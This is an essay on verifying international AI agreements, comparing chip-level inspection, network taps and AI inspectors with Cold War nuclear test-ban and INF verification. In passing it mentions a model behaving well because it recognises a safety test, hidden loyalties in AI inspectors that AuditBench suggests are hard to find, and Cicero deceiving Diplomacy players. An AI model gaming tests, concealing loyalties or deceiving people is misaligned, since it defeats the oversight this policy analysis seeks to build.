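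For AI as a whole, the best evidence would be a fall in the total harm from serious failures while models become more capable and people use them more. Rare catastrophes would not show up in that total until it was too late, so people would also need results from tests that developers had not trained against, and evidence that developers correct dangerous failures before the next, more capable model arrives.

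*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight keeps pace. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the power used for research led by AI. These shares are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served both purposes equally. But they measure effort, which may not match how much the work achieves.

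Nobody has yet shown that safety is catching up with the risks at the leading AI companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

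## Technical verification in place of political trust

Governments usually know even less about AI research in rival countries than about research at home. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune quotes its statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) gives the number of first-day signers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a pause.

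Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the companies want such tools. Two rivals may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does worst if it slows down alone, so both keep racing. States are in the same position. Technical verification could end this deadlock by letting each side check that the other is keeping an agreement instead of taking its word. It would be a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, since the rivals could limit AI without changing their opinion of each other.

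### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which are harder to hide than small ones. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared project took place as described and followed the rules. They would also have to look for undeclared projects in known and hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so close supervision of known data centres achieves little if nobody searches for hidden ones.

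Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle cover all these tasks:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the code and data they used | Hackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
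| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun parts of the declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| Spying | Intelligence agencies look for violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

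Suppose a developer has faked 5 per cent of a training record, and inspectors rerun 60 randomly chosen segments. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95 to the power 60, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors will probably pick at least one fake. They still have to recognise it, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to construct false results that pass inspection. Power readings are less precise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent margin of error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to count as a large project by their definition.

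Whistleblowing is more likely when more people know about a violation. OpenAI publicly credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18 per cent. Whistleblowing will therefore become a weaker check if AI systems take over more of the research.

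### How soon the tools could be ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, because fuller verification would require armies to reveal too much.

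One of their designs relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a file. The code does not reveal the file, but it lets the owner prove later that nobody has altered it. A data centre would produce these codes as it ran. Its owner would later supply the original files to a second, neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded. Agreed software there would test the files and release only the result.

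Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install checking equipment outside the chips in as little as several months. That seems optimistic, because Baker and colleagues say precise checks might need a device for every chip, or millions of devices. New features inside the chips would take years, since manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace their old ones. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some chips already have useful security features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them in a confidential safety test with Anthropic.

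Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second processor beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. The second processor could certify what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that some readers will think this would take too long. It recommends starting soon and argues that even a few prototypes would let countries carry out tests that others could verify.

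### Seven inspections or three

Negotiators have relied on technical verification before. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes the conference in Geneva in July and August 1958, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to detect secret nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because a small explosion and a small earthquake can look alike on a seismograph. The scientists agreed on a network of about 180 stations, with inspectors visiting the sites of suspicious events.

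New data soon undermined the agreement. According to a declassified paper hosted by ICAAD, a human-rights group, underground explosions in Nevada that autumn showed that the conclusions about underground tests needed substantial revision. American physicists then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. *Notes on the Session on Government Science at the SEG Convention*, from 1960, claims that muffling put concealment ahead of detection by a factor of more than 100. The historian Barth found that American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over the instruments, theories and data.

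The theory of muffling was largely right. In 1966 American scientists tested it in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker. But to muffle a five-kiloton bomb fully, a country would have to dig a cavity more than 80 metres across without anyone noticing. A Berfrois review of a book by the seismologist Lynn Sykes describes Sykes's long effort to show that politicians had exaggerated the danger.

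By 1963 the argument had narrowed to the number of inspections. According to TIME, the United States had suggested 20 a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union three. In 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviet side said it might accept two or three.

Suppose that seismographs record 100 ambiguous events a year (an illustrative number) and that inspectors choose among them at random. Seven inspections then give a 7 per cent chance of visiting any particular event, and three give a 3 per cent chance. The odds change with the circumstances:

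| Situation | Seven inspections | Three inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One secret test among 100 events | 7% | 3% |
| At least one of ten secret tests among 100 events | 53% | 27% |
| One secret test among 27 events outside the main earthquake zones | 26% | 11% |
| One secret test among 40 events, after seismology improves | 17.5% | 7.5% |

The third row uses figures from Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He told President Kennedy that about 73 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two small and remote areas. Inspectors there would see little else of military interest, and they could use most of their visits elsewhere. The United States had offered to consider this when allocating inspections, but neither government followed up with a specific proposal.

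Four extra inspections would have mattered to a government that planned a series of secret tests, but no calculation shows that seven inspections were enough and five were too few. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement even within Kennedy's administration about how many it needed. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, says that in April 1963 the Americans and British offered about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. By then the remaining gap seems to have reflected mainly what each government was willing to concede and could defend at home.

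Each side also had reasons for suspicion, and a better seismograph could not remove the Soviet suspicion that inspections would be used to gather other information. Kennedy assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, in a letter published by The American Presidency Project, that he would not use them that way. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, from 1958, lists opening Russia to international inspection among the advantages the West expected from a ban.

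The governments reached agreement in 1963 by limiting the ban to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests eliminated the need for inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers later carried out more than a thousand underground tests.

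Seismology has since improved greatly. The worldwide monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests detected every announced North Korean test, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Yet the treaty is not in force, because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. At first each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, almost three times the number the Soviet Union had refused in 1963. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

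Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options. A complete ban also made checking easier, because a single missile would prove a violation and inspectors didn't have to count them. But political change mattered at least as much. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and accepted the kind of inspection that earlier leaders had called spying. Once he did, American officials became less keen on opening their own sites and reduced their demands.

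The INF Treaty later showed the limits of detection. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and no court or inspector had the power to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

### What people would still have to trust

Verification reduces the need to trust a rival's word, but both sides also need to trust the equipment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory develop verification methods, with help from Nvidia under a defence contract. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a device developed this way. Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals develop simple devices together, publish the designs and take random samples apart. This is practical for a basic sensor but much harder for an advanced chip, because inspectors cannot examine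 the chip's whole structure without destroying it.

Rules on chip location have already caused this kind of dispute. In May 2025 American legislators proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls and later that year developed optional software for checking location. Such checks can reveal smuggling, but they do not show what a chip is computing.

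Someone also has to interpret the results, and it is much harder to tell whether an AI model is too dangerous to release than whether Weinberg's hydrogen bomb has gone off. A network tap could prove that a company ran the required safety test, but the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test. Baker and colleagues leave it to other research to determine which technical rules would make people safer. Even with agreed rules, experts from rival countries may interpret ambiguous data differently, as the seismologists did.

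A further difficulty is what happens after a violation. *p* is the chance of catching a cheat, *G* is what the cheat gains if nobody notices, and *L* is what the cheat loses if someone does. Cheating does not pay on average if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. At 7 per cent it has to be more than 13 times the gain, and at 3 per cent more than 32 times. Engineers can raise the chance of detection, *p*, but only governments can make the penalty, *L*, large and convince others that they will impose it. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and military attack as possible penalties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the choice of response to future work.

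A device could enforce the rules by preventing forbidden work from running. But whoever controls the device could then shut down a rival's data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That protects against abuse, but it could also let an accused state's allies block the penalty.

### When technology outgrows the agreement

The science writer Deborah Shapley, in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980), argued that arms treaties could limit only weapons large enough for satellites to count. Meanwhile, engineers kept making small improvements, a process she called "technology creep". One programming change reduced the typical miss distance of an American missile from 1,020 feet to 600. The change cost only $4 million for all 550 missiles, and no satellite could have detected it.

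A limit on AI chips has a similar weakness. If better methods halve the computing needed for a task every year, the same number of chips can do eight times as much after three years. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability forever. They would use it to oversee the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against them, which is another version of Weinberg's argument for gaining time.

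Shapley also described how a method of verification can lead to new weapons. Reconnaissance satellites let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. As the satellites improved, they could also track armies and fleets in wartime, so both sides developed weapons to destroy them. This fits Ellul's pattern, although satellites had already made two decades of arms control easier. Verification devices in a rival's data centre could likewise be used for espionage or sabotage, which would then require further safeguards.

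### AI systems as inspectors and negotiators

A human inspector who reads a rival's training code cannot forget it. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might do such open-ended checks with less risk of leaking secrets. An agent could examine everything inside a sealed data centre and report only whether the work complied, and the operators could then erase the agent.

However, each state would have to trust the agent, and the AuditBench experiments suggest that a hidden loyalty would be hard to find. The two states could each supply an inspector and investigate whenever either raised an alarm. If each inspector independently missed 20 per cent of violations, only 4 per cent would escape both, though shared blind spots would raise that figure. But if each wrongly accused 1 per cent of honest projects, checking 1,000 of them would produce about 20 false accusations, compared with 10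 for a single inspector. A false alarm between nuclear powers could do far more damage than one inside a company.

Baker and colleagues also consider "AI whistleblowers". States would require companies to train their engineering AIs to refuse to help with a violation and to report it. These AIs could replace some of the human witnesses lost to automation. A determined government could train the behaviour out of its systems, but people would have to do that work, and one of them might report it.

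AI systems might help with negotiation too. In 2022 Meta reported that its system Cicero had ranked in the top 10 per cent of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Peter Park and colleagues later found examples of Cicero deceiving other players. Deception is useful in the game, but it would make an AI system a poor neutral mediator.

A more modest proposal would be a mediator that hears each side's true limit in private. In 1963 it could have asked the Americans for the fewest inspections they would accept and the Soviets for the most they would allow. If the ranges overlapped, it could have announced a number between the two limits without revealing either. But each side would have had a reason to lie to the mediator to get a better number, just as it did in direct negotiations. If the ranges did not overlap, better bargaining alone would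 not have produced a treaty.

### Building trust in small steps

Verification can also create trust instead of replacing it. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and some American officials believed that Soviet tests exceeded the limit. They had estimated the size of the explosions partly from experience in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than the rock at the main Soviet site does. A legal Soviet test could therefore look two or three times larger than it was.

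In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site. Testimony published by the Federation of American Scientists describes this as the first time American scientists had been allowed to monitor any arms control question on Soviet soil. The project expanded to other locations, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, found that the talks of this period changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and that people had misused technical arguments for political ends.

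Countries could start the same way with AI, by jointly checking a few chips running work that neither side considers secret. Mistakes would do little harm, and engineers from both sides would learn which devices they could rely on. The main difficulty is time. The seismic stations came 28 years after the Geneva conference, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

The United States and China are at an early stage of cooperation on AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Talking about incidents is much easier than admitting inspectors to data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About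 AI Development* (2025) assumes that leaders will strongly support cooperation. Harack and colleagues think states could build a robust verification system within a few years with that support, but expect AI computing to remain "largely unverifiable" without it.
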